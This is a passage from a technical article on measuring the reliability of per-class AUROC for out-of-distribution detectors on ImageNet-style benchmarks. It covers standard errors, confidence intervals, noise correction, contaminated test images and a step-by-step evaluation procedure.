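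Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than a random ID input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. The formula needs these terms because the m × n comparisons are not independent. One odd OOD input affects all n comparisons that involve it. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions makes little difference to the result, so they suggest the values for exponential distributions:

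Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

With ImageNet-1K and NINCO, a class would have 50 ID images and about six OOD images if the classifier spread them evenly. For a true AUROC of 0.9, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so

SE = √{[0.090 + 5 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426] / 300} = 0.086

The table gives the standard error for other sample sizes, again with a true AUROC of 0.9.

| ID inputs | OOD inputs | Standard error |
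|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 0.086 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 |
| 900 | 900 | 0.008 |
| 45,000 | 5,879 | 0.003 |

Using a hundred times as many ID images would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the six OOD images. The last row corresponds to a global AUROC for ImageNet-1K against NINCO, which is about thirty times as precise as the AUROC for a single class.

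The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an observed AUROC of 0.9 with 50 ID and 6 OOD images, it would run from 0.73 to 1.07, above the maximum possible value of 1. Hanley and McNeil point out that estimates of a high AUROC are skewed towards 0.5. They recommend an asymmetric interval when the data carry as much information as a set of independent pairs with fewer than about five ranked wrongly. The 300 comparisons here carry only as much information as about twelve independent pairs, of which the detector would rank about one wrongly. An interval calculated on the log-odds scale runs from 0.58 to 0.98, which barely excludes the chance value of 0.5.

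Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, object that real scores often violate the exponential assumption. Without any assumption about the distributions, the standard error can be as high as √(A(1 − A)/min(m, n)), which is 0.12 in this example. They consider that bound too loose to be very useful.

Hanley and McNeil's formula has worked well in practice. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which estimates the error from the actual scores, and reports close agreement on forty tests of software that searches for drug molecules. The two methods differed most on the tests with only eight and sixteen positive cases, and six OOD images is an even smaller sample.

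An evaluator also has to use the observed AUROC in place of the unknown true one. According to *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), the resulting intervals are too narrow partly because the formula underestimates the variance, which can be remedied by subtracting one from each sample size in the denominator. This would raise the standard error in the example from 0.086 to about 0.095. The underestimate is worst when all six OOD images score higher than every ID image, because the observed AUROC is then 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though six images cannot establish perfect detection.

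### The worst of a thousand estimates

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.9 in each of 1,000 classes, and an evaluator measures each class with 50 ID and 6 OOD images. The lowest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst class would have a measured AUROC of about 0.62. The skew towards 0.5 would lower it further. The evaluator would report a serious failure in one class even though the detector performs equally well in all of them. With ten classes and 900 images of each kind per class, the expected minimum is 0.89, so the worst class would look almost the same as the rest.

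Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that noise inflates most summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the largest deviation from the average. For the variance, they derive the size of the error:

Expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An evaluator can therefore subtract the variance due to noise. If the observed AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each has a standard error of 0.086, the true variance is about 0.0100 − 0.0074 = 0.0026, which gives a true standard deviation of about 0.05, half the observed one.

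The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval on such a summary. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the summary each time. Lum and colleagues found that it works badly here, because resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the test data. If 1,000 classes had the same true performance, the true standard deviation would be zero, but the observed one would be about 0.086 and the bootstrap samples would have one of about 0.12. Their corrected estimator subtracts both sources of noise. On a standard dataset of personal incomes, the uncorrected summaries showed significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected one did not.

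### Working with small classes

The bootstrap is more useful for the AUROC of a single class. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a procedure that transfers easily to OOD detection. For each subgroup of patients, the researchers drew 1,000 samples with replacement, calculated the AUROC of each, and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval. They skipped samples that contained only positive or only negative cases. An evaluator of OOD detectors can avoid such samples by resampling the ID and OOD inputs separately. But if every OOD input in a class outranks every ID input, every resample has an AUROC of 1, and the interval shrinks to that single value.

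Setting a minimum number of OOD inputs per class keeps the least reliable results out of the table. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) tests AUROC intervals for credit ratings, where the scarce cases are borrowers who default. With 25 or more defaulters, the choice among three interval methods made little difference. With 20 or fewer, even the best method's intervals contained the true value less often than they should, and with 10 or fewer, the intervals could also make a useful rating look no better than chance. A minimum of 25 OOD inputs per class is therefore a reasonable starting point, although it comes from a different field. Class-wise thresholds need their own minimum number of ID inputs, as explained for conformal thresholds.

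Classes below the minimum count should stay in the table, marked as untested. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to drop small groups or merge them into a mixed "other" category. In OOD detection, a small count means only that the classifier assigned few of this test set's OOD images to the class, and it may assign many more in use.

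Evaluators must also account for the number of tests. If they test 1,000 classes that don't truly differ at the usual 5% level, about 50 will still appear to differ from the average. The Bonferroni correction, which the clinical study used, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 classes, it requires a deviation of about 4.1 standard errors, so a class with six OOD images would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.55 to count as different. At that sample size, evaluators who use the correction will flag almost no classes wrongly but will also miss nearly every real failure.

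Shrinkage combines each class's own estimate with the average of all classes. A class's own result is unbiased but noisy. As *SureMap* (2024) explains for groups in general, the pooled estimate is usually biased for any one group but can still be closer to the truth in small samples because it varies much less. A simple compromise gives the class's own result the weight

w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

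With the numbers above, w is 0.26, so a class with an observed AUROC of 0.60 has a shrunken estimate of 0.82 if the average is 0.90. The structured regression method also uses a group's characteristics to predict its performance, and its developers report reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

Shrinkage usually reduces the average error, but it also pulls the estimate for a failing class towards the mean. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous failure should therefore also look at the unshrunken interval.

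The evaluator can also group similar classes, such as all breeds of dog or all classes with few training images. Averaging the within-class AUROCs of twenty classes reduces the standard error from 0.086 to about 0.019. Pooling the inputs of the twenty classes into one AUROC would bring back the cross-class comparisons that the evaluation is meant to exclude. The evaluator must fix the rule for forming groups before anyone sees the results, because a group made up of the twenty lowest estimates would look bad even if every class had the same true AUROC.

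### Contaminated test images

Contaminated OOD test images show an object from a training class. When a good detector accepts one, the evaluation wrongly counts it as a miss. These false misses are concentrated in the class of the object shown, as in the earlier hayfield example.

The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues that led to NINCO covered samples from twelve OOD test sets. The figures leave out unclear images.

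| OOD test set | Contents | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | living things | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | other ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | other ImageNet classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | patterned objects | 25.6% |
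| ImageNet-O | other ImageNet classes | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | patterned objects | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | everyday photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | plants | 2.5% |

Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly overlap with the ImageNet class "mushroom", and many ocean scenes in Places show a "seashore". Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras.

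Even a fairly clean test set can badly distort the result for one class. At a contamination rate of 2.5%, about 250 of the 10,000 iNaturalist plant images would contain ID objects. Suppose all 250 fall in one class along with 50 real OOD images, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on real OOD images and 0.50 on the contaminated ones. The global AUROC would fall by only 0.01, but that class's AUROC would fall from 0.95 to 0.58.

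Contamination also penalises better models. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a fruit bat has oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image as in-distribution, which counts as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for MSP to flag the image, which counts as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

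*COSTARR* (2025), which introduced a later detector, reports the same problem. It examined the Places images that its detector accepted and an earlier one rejected, and found that every one clearly overlapped with the ImageNet training data. This explanation favors the paper's own detector, since it turns apparent errors into correct answers, but it agrees with the independent audit. The paper left test sets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results.

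The ID images need checking too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images (out of 50,000) that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Of these, 980 were too ambiguous to label, and another 655 showed a recognisable object from outside the classes. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. A detector that flags this image as OOD is right, but the evaluation counts a false alarm. With 50 images per class, each such image can add two percentage points to a class's false alarm rate.

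Rozumnyi and colleagues use the 655 images as a new OOD test set, which is much harder than NINCO. Every detector they tested missed at least 51% of the OOD images when accepting 95% of ID images. But the set averages less than one image per ImageNet class, so it is too small for per-class evaluation.

A different error can occur when researchers use a training class as OOD data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the images of the supposed OOD class remained in the data used to fit the detector. The detector had learned to treat the class as in-distribution, which reversed the scores. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the fitting data before concluding that the detector is at fault.

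### A procedure

An evaluator can take these problems into account by working in the following order.

1. Fix the OOD score and the global threshold on held-out ID data, for example at a false alarm rate of 5%, and keep other ID images for the test. Decide on the minimum count and any groups of classes at the same time.
2. For each predicted class, tabulate the number of ID and OOD inputs, the within-class AUROC, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, with intervals. The clinical study used Wilson intervals for rates, which work for small counts. Three false alarms among 50 ID images give an interval of 2% to 16%, and no misses among six OOD images give 0% to 39%.
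3. Test whether the classes differ by more than noise. Subtract the noise from the observed variance first, then test individual classes with a correction for multiple comparisons.
4. Inspect the images in the worst classes for contamination, wrong ID labels and a dominant kind of OOD input. Plot the ID and OOD scores to see whether they overlap or the threshold is in the wrong place.
5. Repeat the evaluation on a second OOD set, because the classes that fail may depend on the set.

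The third step needs to differ from the clinical recipe, which compared each subgroup's AUROC with the AUROC of all other patients pooled. In OOD detection, pooling the other classes would include cross-class comparisons, so the right reference is the average of the other classes' within-class AUROCs.

The fourth step can introduce bias if the evaluator removes contaminated images only from the worst classes, because their scores improve while the scores of other equally contaminated classes do not. The evaluator has to apply the same cleaning rule to every class. The worst classes also have to be remeasured on new images, since their first scores were partly due to bad luck. If the test set is large enough, the evaluator can choose the worst classes on one half and measure them on the other.

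Repeating the evaluation over random splits shows whether the same class is usually the worst. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies this check to conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each demographic group. The prediction sets of one group grew the most in 66 of 100 random splits. The same group's coverage error worsened the most in only 18, so which group did worst on that measure was mostly a matter of chance. Even the more stable result, on set size, may be due to the group having only 45 calibration cases.

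For the fifth step, an evaluator with only one OOD set can divide it by class. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) point out that a detector's results on one dataset can vary considerably with the split. They divide the ID images so that every part has the same mix of classes, but keep all images of an OOD class in the same part, so each part tests the detector on different kinds of OOD input. Keeping each OOD class together also prevents a detector trained with outliers from seeing the OOD classes it will be tested on.

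Noise lowers the correlation between per-class results on two OOD sets. If the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.05 between classes and each estimate has a standard error of 0.086, the correlation would be only about 0.26, even if each class's true AUROC were the same on both sets. Unless the classes have enough images, a low correlation is not evidence that failures depend on the OOD set.

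### When is one number enough?

The global AUROC needs far less data than per-class AUROCs. With 200 ID and 200 OOD images, its standard error at a true value of 0.9 is 0.016. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900 requires 176 positive and 176 negative cases in each of two groups. At that rate, a thousand classes would require 176,000 OOD images, thirty times as many as NINCO contains. The global figure is also easier to compare across papers, because different classifiers assign the same OOD images to different classes.

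*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, by Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, gives another reason to look at the whole test set. A deployed system needs a threshold that works for unseen OOD inputs, but benchmarks often choose a different threshold for each OOD dataset, which no real system can do. The paper recommends setting one threshold on ID data or on a separate OOD validation set and keeping it for all test sets.

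They also want detectors to tolerate a slightly misplaced threshold. A detector that gives all ID inputs a score of 0 and all OOD inputs a score of 1 has a perfect AUROC, but so does one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), distinguishes the two by averaging the areas under the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Lower is better. The first detector has an AUTC of 0 and the second 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a detector that guesses.

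AUTC was tested on two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP, which uses distances in feature space. With small ImageNet pictures as OOD data, ODIN had the better AUROC (99.11% against 97.38%) but the worse AUTC (33.57% against 26.42%). Results at the tested thresholds do not clearly support the AUTC ranking. Switching from a threshold set on ID data to one set on CIFAR-100 reduced ODIN's miss rate from 4.30% to 0.46% and SNGP's from 14.11% to 3.19%. SNGP's miss rate therefore changed more in percentage points, despite its better AUTC, although its false alarm rate changed less.

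AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could stretch scores of 0.49 and 0.51 to 0 and 1 and adjust the threshold to match. The AUTC would become perfect, but the system would make the same decisions. Their advice to report both error rates at one fixed threshold avoids this problem.

For a system with a global threshold, those two overall rates are enough if errors are about equally harmful in every class and the test set has roughly the mix of inputs that the system will receive in use. A global AUROC is also adequate for a first comparison of many detectors. If a project needs a cautious figure, for example for certification, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes a "conformal AUROC", which raises the measured false alarm rates to allow for the limited number of ID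 test images.

A global figure is not enough when some classes matter more than others. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier labels 900 OOD inputs "stop" and 100 "end of speed limit". One detector misses 100 of the "stop" inputs and none of the others, while a second detector misses 50 in each class. Both have a miss rate of 10%. But if a miss in the "end of speed limit" class is twenty times as harmful as one in the "stop" class, the first detector's total harm is 100 and the second's is 1,050. Hanley and McNeil similarly warn that the AUROC gives both types of error equal weight and leaves out their actual consequences.

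When errors in some classes matter more than in others, the evaluation also becomes more manageable, because the developer can collect OOD images for only the few most important classes. One way is to run the classifier on a large pool of photographs, keep the ones it labels "end of speed limit", and remove any that show a sign from a training class. Selecting images by predicted class does not bias the within-class AUROC, which already compares only inputs with the same prediction, but selecting them by confidence would. For example, ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so it is unusually hard for MSP on that network. With 50 ID and 200 OOD images in each of ten important classes, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.9 is about 0.02, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level only to 0.5%.
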